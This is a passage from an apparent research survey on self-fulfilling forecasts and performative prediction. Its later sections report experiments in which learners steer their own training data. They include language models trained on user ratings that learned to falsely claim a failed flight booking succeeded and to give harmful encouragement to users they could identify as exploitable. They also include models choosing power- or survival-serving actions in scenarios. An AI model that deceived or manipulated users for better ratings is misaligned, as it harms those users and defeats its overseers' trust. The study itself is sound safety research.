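The matter remained unsettled, though Rubi and Johannes side more with Hubinger. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it predicts, and they think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default. But Hubinger's argument is about what a predictor knows. A predictor that foresees its own answer and readers' reactions to it can use this knowledge to report the correct 70 percent just as well as to report 85. To steer, it would also have to choose its answer by the score it expects after people react. Training on archived data neither rewards nor punishes this, because both ways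 of choosing give the same answer when nobody reacts.

A predictor can also make self-fulfilling forecasts without a model of itself. Maxwell's follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a predictor that has noticed a machine whose predictions always seem to come true. The machine may be the predictor itself or another company's. To forecast an event that depends on the machine's announcement, the predictor takes the following steps.

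1. It guesses what the machine will announce, say 40 percent.
2. It works out what would happen after that announcement. With a slope of 0.3 and a fixed point of 70 percent, the event would have a probability of 61 percent.
3. It concludes that the machine will not announce 40 percent, since the machine is always right, and tries 61 percent instead.
4. It repeats the process, getting 67.3 and then 69.2 percent, and stops close to 70.

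This is the same sequence that retraining produces, but it happens inside a single calculation, before anyone has seen a forecast. It could therefore happen in a model trained only on archived data. A similar sequence would occur if a predictor simulated a second predictor that was itself simulating a third, with each one reacting to the forecast of the predictor it simulates.

Maxwell acknowledged in the comments that the process might not work every time, because a change that makes one part of the predicted story more plausible can make another part less plausible. But a story in which the trusted machine turns out to be right will be among the most plausible, so a good search will tend to find it.

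Maxwell offered a prize for a clear account of how a dualist predictor could go wrong, and awarded it to the commenter Bunthut. In Bunthut's example, the predictor believes that the metal box on the desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive 100 years. A low answer would make them switch to paper and buy paperclips, so the predictor expects the box to give the lowest probability that would be correct once given. The predictor is in fact the box, so it gives that answer, which is correct.

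Checking forecasts against outcomes could never correct this belief, since every forecast based on it comes true. But the example doesn't explain why a predictor would start to believe it. The training data would have to suggest a particular aim, such as making paperclips, and records from before the box existed seem unlikely to do so.

Byrnes described a more ordinary way that a predictor could start choosing outputs for their effects, through a mistake in reasoning. Suppose the solar-cell system assigns an 80 percent probability to the answer "pyrite" and a 10 percent probability to reading a certain odd article about pyrite next. It then infers that giving the answer would certainly lead to reading the article. These probabilities are inconsistent, because reading the article must be at least as likely as giving the answer.

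The system should raise the probability of the article to 80 percent. It could also make its probabilities consistent by lowering that of "pyrite" to 10 percent, but then it would be avoiding an answer because of what would follow. Byrnes expected such systems to make the right correction more often than not, but saw no way to guarantee it. The commenter replied that a language model that predicts one word at a time does not need to look ahead like this, and that the problem did not seem to occur in systems at the time.

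In the later post *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes says he moved on to other topics because he had come to think that prediction alone would probably not produce AI with general, human-level abilities. He now expects such a system to combine a predictive model with components that learn from rewards. Those components would choose actions for their consequences, whether or not the predictor had goals of its own.

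### Arbitrary and pursued fixed points

A predictor without a goal may make harmful self-fulfilling forecasts that look goal-directed. In a comment on Maxwell's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple model with two possible outcomes, A and B. If the predictor names A, A happens 99 percent of the time, and if it names B, B always happens. The predictor's model of the world leaves out its own influence and treats each outcome's frequency as constant. It learns these frequencies from experience and names A or B at random in the same proportion.

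If the predictor names B in a share $x$ of cases, B happens in a slightly larger share, $x + 0.01(1-x)$. The predictor therefore learns to name B a little more often, which makes B more common still. If developers retrained it from scratch after each large batch of predictions, it would name A half as often after about 69 rounds and eventually name B every time.

The predictor reached the only perfectly predictable outcome without seeking it, although to an observer it would seem to have sought it out. A small change to the model shows this. Suppose that B happens only 98 percent of the time after the predictor names it. A predictor that chose its answers to be right as often as possible would then always name A. Kosoy's predictor would instead settle on naming B one-third of the time, because that is the only rate at which B happens as often as the predictor names it.

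A fixed point that a predictor reaches this way is arbitrary in that nothing selected it for its score or consequences. A predictor pursues a fixed point if it compares several and chooses one because of what the choice brings about. The bank-run example shows how much this difference can matter if we imagine 1,000 such banks, each with its own predictor.

| How each predictor arrives at its forecast | Expected number of bank runs |
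|---|---|
| It starts near 10 percent and retrains | 100 |
| It starts anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, with equal chances, and retrains | 420 |
| It reports whatever has the best expected quadratic score | 946 |

Arbitrary fixed points do harm, causing 320 more runs here than the best fixed point does. Developers can guard against this by choosing where training starts. If a predictor first learns from records in which about one bank in ten failed, retraining will keep its forecast near 10 percent. This does not protect against a predictor that compares forecasts and picks the best-scoring one, because it will announce that a run is certain wherever its training started.

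A predictor can also do harm by pursuing its score where no fixed point exists, as in Hudson's intensive-care example.

Pursuit would also become more dangerous as predictors improved. A more capable predictor that only drifts would reach a fixed point faster, but one that searches would find forecasts with larger effects on the world. Rubi and Johannes note that life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead. Hudson, citing 2023 work by Hubinger and colleagues, also mentions this as the worst case. The predictor's answers would have to be able to lead people to such an outcome, and most forecasts have far less influence than that.

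Some cases are hard to classify. In another comment on Maxwell's post, Demski imagined a person who often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to do what it says. The machine's first answers make the person's habits slightly more regular. The machine learns those habits, its answers reinforce them, and they become more regular still. Training only fits the machine to what the person did, yet the machine and the person together behave like a process that searches for predictable habits. Demski added that if the machine could predict this process, it might give the final answer at once.

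The causal test can help distinguish the two kinds of fixed point. All strictly proper scoring rules have the same fixed points, but the rules can rank those points differently. In the bank-run example, the exponential rule gives a better score to the correct forecast of 90 percent, and its mirror image gives a better score to the correct forecast of 10 percent. If developers switch from one rule to the other, a predictor that drifts into fixed points should end up at the same one as before, while one that pursues its score should move to the other.

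The switch would not reveal the goal of Bunthut's box, which chooses the correct forecast that leads to the most paperclips, regardless of the score. To detect that goal, an experimenter would have to suspect that it was paperclips and then change which forecast leads to more of them.

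## Experiments on learning systems that influence their own data

Researchers have built environments in which a learning system can affect its own future data, to test whether it learns to exploit that influence during training. Nearly all of these environments are simulations, so the results show what a training method can produce but not how often this happens in real products.

### Two unit tests for steering

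Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran the first experiments of this kind. They built two simple environments, which they called unit tests. In each, a learner can improve its results by doing the task as intended or by giving up some of its present score to make the next round easier, and it fails the test if it does the latter.

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both are zero on average, so the most accurate prediction is zero for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of $\sigma^2$, unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly zero.

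Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 in that round and lowers it by $\sigma^2$ in the next. If $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25, a learner that minimized its total error would make this wrong prediction in every round.

Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it treats each number as fixed and so pulls both predictions toward zero. Krueger and his co-authors then added population-based training, a selection method that Hudson lists as a route to steering. It trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often failed the test, although the loss was the same as before.

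In the second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. The training program counted only the current reward, so the intended behavior was to defect every time. REINFORCE, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely, almost always produced learners that defected. With population-based training added, many learners cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent selection.

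Selection had this effect even when it occurred after every round and used only that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because learners change slowly. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and so receives 0, while a habitual defector receives −1/2. Selection on a single round can therefore favor learners for the effects of their earlier moves. In a separate experiment, an outer loop that rewarded the sum of several rounds also led to cooperation.

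I count both results as steering by the training process as a whole, since it favored learners for making their own data easier. The same mechanism operates when a company releases several versions of a predictor and keeps the most accurate. A commenter on the online post *Open Problems with Myopia* applies the result to current AI systems that seek rewards. They expect training that rewards individual actions to favor defection, but think selection between whole policies might favor cooperation.

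One learner failed the second test without any outer loop. It used Q-learning, which in this case kept an average of the rewards that had followed each action and chose the action with the higher average nine times out of ten. If the previous action were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But this learner tends to repeat itself, so each action usually follows the same action, which can make the two averages equal. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner kept cooperating most of the time.

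Those runs needed a favorable start. The experimenters gave the learner a made-up memory of a defection that had earned −1/2, and set the first round as if it had just cooperated. Without this help, it always learned to defect. Since chance determined which runs ended in cooperation, cooperation looks more like an arbitrary fixed point than one the learner pursued, and I would call it influence without steering. In a related result, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues proved in *Self-play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners playing against themselves learn to cooperate if their initial reward estimates are optimistic enough.

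The 2020 paper also proposes a remedy called context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every round, so the benefit of its cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

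### Recommenders that change their users

The same researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a reader will click, and the service puts an article drawn from those predictions at the top of the page. When a reader sees an article there, readers of the same type become more interested in similar ones. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interests them. The network can therefore become more accurate by learning what readers like, by changing what they like, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

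Even without selection among networks, the network changed its readers, and after a few hundred steps a single type of reader usually dominated the audience. The network influenced readers without steering them, because gradient descent only fitted it to the latest clicks. The experimenters then trained 20 networks together and copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. With this selection, accuracy and the audience's makeup changed faster, with accuracy improving, and readers' interests moved further from where they had started.

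More accurate networks might change readers more just because they learn faster, so the paper also compares networks at the same level of accuracy. Networks trained with selection had changed their readers more than the others had when accuracy was above about 60 percent, and less when it was below. The extra change above 60 percent is evidence of steering, although it comes from a simulation that its designers call an extremely crude representation of reality.

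Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in this simulation. Each copy of the service soon had a different audience, so the best predictions for one copy were wrong for the next. Context swapping also requires several separate copies of the environment. A company might create these by dividing its users into groups, but a forecaster of a national election has only one electorate.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that maximize engagement instead of accuracy. In their simulation, each user's taste and each item's content are directions on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two match. Users start with tastes near 130 degrees and choose items close to their taste, with some randomness. Their tastes drift toward whatever they expect to see more of, but users also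 resist moving far from what they currently like.

The researchers made choices less random for users with tastes near 80 degrees and especially near 270 degrees. A recommender can get more engagement from these users, so it can increase engagement by shifting other users' tastes toward those angles. One recommender maximized only immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction.

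To measure the shift, Carroll and colleagues scored the items that users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. These last tastes stand in for how tastes would change naturally. A recommender that changes people a lot will score well on the first measure and badly on the other two. The researchers also trained versions of both recommenders to maximize all three scores together.

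| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that maximized long-term engagement drove most users toward one part of the circle, where they engaged with items they would not have liked before. This is steering in a broad sense, with engagement in place of accuracy, because training rewarded early recommendations for the engagement they produced later. The recommender that maximized immediate engagement moved users in the same direction, but less far. This was only influence, because training did not reward it for moving them.

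A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, then used it in place of the users. They trained the long-term recommender entirely on this network and tested it on the original simulated users. Its total was 3.36, lower than that of the recommender trained on those users directly. This supports the argument by Kenton and colleagues that training on a model of the viewer doesn't remove the incentive to change viewers.

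The stand-in also made this recommender look safer than it was, estimating its total at 7.17. Its estimate for the version trained on all three scores was much closer, at 15.15 against a true total of 15.52. The stand-in still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a company relying on it would have underestimated the problem most for the worst recommender.

These results depend heavily on the simulation. The researchers chose a setting in which long-term training would lead the system to act on its incentive to change users, and they note that not all real settings will be like this. The model of how tastes change comes from economic theory, and actual users may resist change more, or change for reasons unrelated to what they expect to see.

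### Language models trained on fixed text and on reactions

A language model first learns to predict the next word in archived text, which its predictions cannot change. The online post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that this makes the training "consequence-blind", at least while people write all the text.

The post distinguishes this from ignoring the future. A model may have to work out how the opponent will reply to predict the next move in a chess game. It may also start retrieving facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as the name appears, because they could help with predictions several words later. Training rewards this preparation, even if it makes the prediction of the next word somewhat less accurate.

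Training does not reward a model for making later text easier to predict. A commenter on the post gives an example with pairs of numbers. If the first is 0, the second is always 0, and if the first is 1, the second follows a complicated pattern. A model that could choose the first number would do best to choose 0. However, training supplies the true first number before the model predicts the second, so predicting 0 too often only adds errors. The post warns that the trained model could still behave differently.

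Training on people's reactions removes this protection. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the next round used new conversations.

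In one setting, a flight-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users wanted approval for a harmful plan, such as returning to drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. In a third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

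The third setting is the clearest case of steering because the model raised its ratings by changing what users did, although this again involves ratings rather than accuracy. Encouraging someone who already wants approval is closer to flattery, since it earns a better rating without necessarily changing what the user wants.

In the setting where users wanted approval, the researchers also ran a version in which only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. When the researchers changed the character traits in a description and kept the rest nearly identical, the advice changed too. This resembles the causal test for goals, since the traits indicated how the user would react. However, the finished model may have learned which replies go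 with which traits without predicting anyone's reaction.

Williams and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the model trained with 2 percent such users from the original.

Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, had little effect. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

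The researchers used simulated users instead of real people and designed them to reward bad behavior. The model also did not learn long plans. Most training covered one or two exchanges, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a less contrived reward. Two language models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model produced two versions, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to produce the winning version. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments on both versions.

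The table shows the results of the second method. The win rate is how often readers preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 percent would mean no improvement. The last two columns show how often a third language model judged that a message misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Model and task | Win rate after training | False content before | False content after |
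|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases. The paper also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior, and harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both methods. Harmful content and success didn't always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more often, while Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more often.

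The study shows steering in the same broad sense, because training favored messages for their effect on readers, but it does not show that the models intended to deceive anyone. Learning to predict the readers' comments made little difference to harmful content on average, which suggests that the harm came mainly from selecting the winning messages. When human participants compared Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), so the gain was not limited to simulated readers.

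None of these language models gave probabilities of future events. A more direct experiment would ask a language model for the same forecast twice, telling it once that the answer will stay private and once that a newspaper will publish it. No such experiment appears to have been published.

To show steering, the experimenter would also have to vary how strongly readers react while keeping everything else the same, as in the test with three slopes. Even then, imitation could explain a difference. A model that has read stories about cunning forecasters might exaggerate because the question resembles one of them, even if its training never rewarded exaggeration.

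### Text about AI as training data for later AI

A model's training data is fixed while it trains, but later training data may include text that earlier models wrote or inspired. If most writing about AI systems describes them deceiving their developers, a model that learns to predict this text may make the descriptions true by behaving the same way when someone asks it to act as an AI assistant.

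Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models had the same design and nearly the same 550 billion or so tokens (words or parts of words) of training data. The first model received ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1 percent of artificial documents, such as news reports and stories. AI systems behaved badly in the documents given to one of these models and well in those given to the other.

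The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one that an AI's developers would want and one that served the AI's own power or survival. They based some scenarios on articles and others on textbooks, and wrote artificial documents only about the scenarios based on articles. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
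|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Each article scenario had about 2,800 documents of each kind, in which an AI faced a similar situation and made a choice, so some of the effect on those scenarios could come from recalling the documents. Recall would not explain the fall to 6 percent on the textbook scenarios. But the documents about badly behaved AI made no difference on the textbook scenarios, so the evidence that good examples improve behavior is much stronger than the evidence that extra bad ones worsen it.

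The effect of good examples persisted when the researchers trained the models further to be helpful and safe assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action in 9 percent of article scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the model trained on ordinary text after this further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that training a model on bad behavior early may make that behavior easier to train away later.

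Developers may not need to train a new model from scratch to get these benefits. An assistant that saw good examples only in the last 1 percent of its initial training chose the bad action about 15 percent of the time without any special instruction, compared with 13 percent when the examples were present throughout. The models with good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability.

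The models were much smaller than leading systems, and choosing between two written options is far easier than carrying out a deception. Because training was expensive, the researchers could not repeat each run to see how much the results varied by chance.

The experiment shows that text about AI can influence a model's behavior without the model steering that influence. Training rewarded each model only for predicting its documents, not for how those documents changed its behavior. The experiment tested only one part of the loop, the effect of text about AI on a model trained on it. In the full loop, the model's behavior would have to change what people or other models write, and a later model would have to train on the result.

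Even the full loop would not reward a model for shaping its successors if each model only learned to predict the latest archive. Selection could change this, as it did in the unit tests. If developers ran several loops and kept the line of models with the best scores, they could favor models whose text made their successors' task easier.

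## Experiments with voters and users of online platforms

In the simulations, researchers chose how strongly people would react to a model's output. To measure how strongly real people react, a researcher has to change a forecast and observe what they do, or find a case where something else changed it.

### Win probabilities and the decision to vote

A news site can report the same polls as a candidate's likely share of the vote or as the candidate's chance of winning. The chance of winning is usually much further from 50 percent. If a candidate is forecast to get 52 percent of the vote, and the standard error (the typical size of the forecast's error) is two points, the chance of winning is about 84 percent.

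Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested how people react to the two formats in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). In their first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared most of their views. Some saw a forecast of A's vote share, some saw A's chance of winning, and some saw both. The table shows the average answers of people who saw only one format, for the most favorable forecast in each. Both forecasts came from the same simulated polls.

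| Forecast shown | Vote share people expected for A | Chance of winning people gave A |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected something close to a landslide. Some of them had confused the probability with the vote share. Across all the forecasts, almost 9 percent of those who saw only a probability estimated a vote share within one point of it.

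About 93 percent of participants said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw, but saying so costs nothing. In the second experiment, 1,171 people therefore played a game in which voting cost money. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams in each of five rounds. In each round, players saw a forecast and then decided whether to pay $1 to vote, which supposedly raised their team's chance of winning. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

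The forecasts were random numbers, so any link between forecast and voting had to come from the players' reactions. A win probability 20 points away from 50 percent lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 points (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 10.2). Voting fell whether the player's team was ahead or behind. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

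Players seem to have relied on a rough sense of whether either side could still win, rather than calculating whether voting would make them money. Winning paid $4 more than losing, so a $1 vote made money on average only if it had more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the round. That chance shrinks quickly as a group grows, but in a follow-up with 238 people, players reacted to the forecast about equally whether they believed their group had 32 members or 512.

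### From the game to real elections

Westwood and colleagues suggested that probability forecasts may have helped Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton in 2016. Published forecasts gave Clinton a 70 to 99 percent chance of winning, and the sites that carried them had mostly left-leaning audiences. She lost Pennsylvania by 0.7 points. In an otherwise tied state, a candidate would lose by that much if 1.4 percent of their voters stayed home and all of their opponent's voters still voted.

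The claim started an argument even before the paper was published. In the blog post *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) recounts the forecaster Nate Silver's objection that probability forecasts had left people underconfident, which would contradict the theory. Gelman could not find this result in the paper, but the paper does report that people who saw an 87 percent chance put it at about 70 percent. They were also overconfident about the margin, expecting A to get nearly 65 percent of the vote. Silver's objection works only if turnout depends on people's beliefs about the chance of winning and not on their beliefs about the margin, and the experiment didn't test which one matters.

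Oleg Urminsky raised a better objection. In four similar studies with 854 participants, he and Lucy Shen had found no significant effect of the forecast's format on whether people said they would vote. A co-author of *Projecting Confidence* replied that such questions can't detect an effect when nearly everyone says yes, which was why the study put a price on voting. Urminsky also pointed out that the two formats mislead people least in close races, where a few abstentions could change the winner, and most in lopsided ones, where it would take many. Gelman said he didn't know whether forecasts can swing an election.

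Field experiments have also had mixed results. Westwood and colleagues cite one in which people who were told by telephone that a race was close were more likely to vote. They also cite others in which postcards with the same kind of message made no difference, though nobody knows how many people read them.

### French voters who already knew the result

Until 2005, all French citizens voted for president on a Sunday. At 8 p.m. in Paris, television channels announced estimates that were usually within 0.3 percentage points of each candidate's final share. It was still morning in French Polynesia and early afternoon in the French Caribbean, so many people there voted after learning who had won. A reform moved voting in these western territories to Saturday.

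Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, used the change as a natural experiment. Between the 2002 and 2007 elections, average turnout rose from 46 to 65 percent in the five western territories. It rose from 55 to 64 percent in four territories east of the mainland, where people had never known the result before voting. The difference between the two increases, about 11 points before rounding, is the paper's estimate of how much knowing the result had lowered turnout.

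That comparison has only 36 observations, one for each territory in each round of the two elections. Adding mainland France and every presidential election from 1981 to 2012 gave estimates between 6 and 18 points. As a check, the researchers looked at parliamentary elections, in which the mainland's votes don't decide who represents Martinique, and found no significant change in turnout.

The western territories had about 1.5 percent of the electorate, and in nearly every round they could not have changed the outcome even if everyone there had voted the same way. So the forecast had a large effect on turnout in Martinique but almost none on who became president.

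If the slope from the voting game held up to a forecast of 100 percent, the fall would be about 8.6 points. This is close to the French figure, which is some evidence that the game reflects how real voters behave. The match may be partly luck, though, because the French voters on Saturday had seen ordinary opinion polls, not a forecast of even odds.

A smaller effect appeared in 2017, when Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before voting ended in France. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout fell by 3 to 4 percentage points after publication. A later comparison with the 2022 election put the drop at 1.1 points. Polls had shown Emmanuel Macron well ahead of Marine Le Pen for weeks, so people learned little new from the exit polls, and many had already voted.

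### Reactions that cancel out

Morton and colleagues also looked for a bandwagon effect. Before the reform, the western territories tended to favor whoever was winning on the mainland, and afterwards this pattern reversed. The evidence is limited because it covers only four rounds of voting after the reform. It also can't distinguish people who switched to the winner from supporters of the winner who became more eager to vote. The 2017 exit polls, by contrast, may have produced a small underdog effect.

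Both effects can occur in the same election, in which case the total may barely change. In a hypothetical town, 550 people support A and 450 support B, and 60 percent of each group normally vote. A newspaper then gives A a 90 percent chance of winning.

| Reaction to the forecast | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 270 | 55% |
| 20 of B's voters switch to A | 350 | 250 | 58% |
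| 20 voters switch each way | 330 | 270 | 55% |
| Turnout falls 6.9 points on both sides | 292 | 239 | 55% |
| Turnout falls 6.9 points among A's supporters only | 292 | 270 | 52% |

The 6.9-point drop comes from the voting game. If it affects both sides equally, the number of votes falls by a tenth and A's share stays the same.

The response function for A's victory can therefore be flat or steep, depending on who reacts. If the standard error of A's share is four points, A's real chance of winning is 89 percent when nobody reacts or the reactions cancel, but 69 percent when all of A's supporters see the forecast and only they react. In the second case, a forecast of about 77 percent would match A's real chance of winning, and Simon showed that such a forecast must exist. If only a tenth of A's supporters see the newspaper, a forecast of 90 percent leaves A with an 88 percent chance, and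 the self-defeating effect would be very hard to detect in a real election.

Even if voters' reactions to a forecast would cancel out when everyone sees it, a website could shift the vote by showing different forecasts to different people. For instance, it could show A's lead only to people who like to back a winner. A newspaper can't do this because it prints the same number for everyone.

An experiment on ordinary voters would also miss a forecast's influence on a few powerful people. According to Westwood and colleagues, the Obama administration's confidence that Clinton would win reportedly contributed to its muted response to Russian interference in 2016. They add that the FBI director, James Comey, said he told Congress about a reopened investigation into her emails shortly before the vote partly because he was certain she would win.

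### Prediction-market odds in the 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, many Americans were seeing live prediction-market odds in the news. Lang and Price (2026), in *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets*, reported that election betting had surged on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket but was still a small part of their trading. A price of 90 cents on a one-dollar contract is in effect a 90 percent forecast, so the voting game is relevant to these odds too.

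Maryland's elections chief, Jared DeMarinis, feared that lopsided odds would keep people from voting, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). The clearest trouble that year came after the vote for mayor of Los Angeles. In June, the odds had favored Spencer Pratt to reach the runoff, and when he didn't, influencers presented the odds as evidence of fraud. Their claims may have damaged trust in the count, but they couldn't change votes already cast.

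*Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that odds matter more because they give everyone the same idea of who can win than because they persuade people. Some voters may then move to the leader or lose interest, while journalists treat the number as shorthand for momentum. One of its examples is the betting on whether Joe Biden would drop out of the 2024 presidential race. The odds rose from about 19 percent before his debate with Trump to about 50 percent the next day. Since the debate itself alarmed Biden's party, we can't tell from the rise how much the odds added to the pressure on him.

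The exchanges say their markets are accurate and hard to manipulate. ABC News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026) reports that Kalshi's research found events priced at 60 percent happened nearly 60 percent of the time. But odds that influenced voters could be just as accurate, because a self-fulfilling forecast at a fixed point also comes true at the predicted rate.

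Kalshi's other argument is that anyone who pushes a price away from the truth loses money to traders who push it back. This works well when the price doesn't affect the outcome. But if pushing a candidate's price up by ten points also raised the candidate's real chance by four, the price would be only six points too high, and the other traders would have less to gain by correcting it.

Some traders can affect the result more directly. ABC News also reported that in August, Kalshi fined a North Carolina congressional candidate and suspended her for three years because she had traded on her own race. A candidate is much like the trader in Demski's story who can arrange the merger they have bet on.

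None of this coverage includes an estimate of how much odds changed turnout, donations or campaign decisions. To make one, a researcher would need odds that changed for a reason unrelated to the race. A similar change occurred on election night in 2018, when the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues show that the odds of that outcome on PredictIt, a betting site, then rose above 50 percent. This is good evidence that one forecast can affect another, and a similar error a week before an election could show whether forecasts also affect voters.

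### Search rankings and performative power

Researchers can measure influence more easily on a search engine, where people make thousands of choices a day and the order of the results can vary from one search to the next. A ranking is a kind of prediction, since the top result is the one the engine rates as most likely to be what the user wants.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured what they call performative power, the largest average change in people's behavior that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. If $a_0$ is the present algorithm, $a$ is an alternative and $z_i(a)$ is what happens in case $i$ under that alternative, then

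$$\text{PP} = \max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\,\big|z_i(a_0) - z_i(a)\big|.$$

Here a case is a single search, $N$ is the number of searches, and $z_i$ is 1 if the user clicks the result that normally comes first and 0 otherwise.

The formula uses absolute values, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. In the town where 20 voters switch each way, 40 of the 600 voters change their vote, so the formula gives about 0.07 even though the total stays the same. But nobody can observe the same search under two arrangements. An experiment can only compare average clicks between groups of searches, which gives a lower bound on performative power.

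The researchers wrote a browser extension that sometimes rearranged search results before the user saw them, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. More than 80 people used it for their everyday searches over five months, making about 57,000 searches. When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, that result lost 42 percent of its clicks on average. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss was 66 percent, averaged over searches where such features normally appear. The effect of position was larger on Microsoft's Bing, but the estimate was less precise because there were fewer searches.

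The last arrangement resembles a practice for which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had moved rival price-comparison sites down its results, often by several places, and displayed its own service in prominent boxes. Suppose a rival site gets half of its visitors from searches where it comes first. It would lose about 21 percent of its visitors if it were moved down one place in all those searches, and about a third if the boxes were added too.

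If developers retrained a ranking on raw clicks, a result that had dropped one place would look 42 percent less appealing, and its lower position would seem justified. Extra patrols seem to confirm a crime forecast in much the same way.

Yet the experiment can't show whether Google's ranking system exploits this influence. The extension chose the order at random, so the experiment measured how users react to position, not why Google ranks results as it does. The voting game has the same limitation, because no forecaster chose its numbers. The causal test for steering would vary how strongly users follow the ranking while their real preferences stay the same, and only Google could easily run it.

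Performative power limits how much a platform could gain by steering. Suppose a model predicts clicks and its loss is squared error. Switching one outcome between click and no click changes the loss by at most 1, so the steering term in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula can lower the average loss by no more than the performative power. This means a platform with almost no power has almost nothing to gain by steering. The browser experiment can't show that this is true of Google, because it gives only a lower bound on the company's power.

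### Listeners who try to train their recommender

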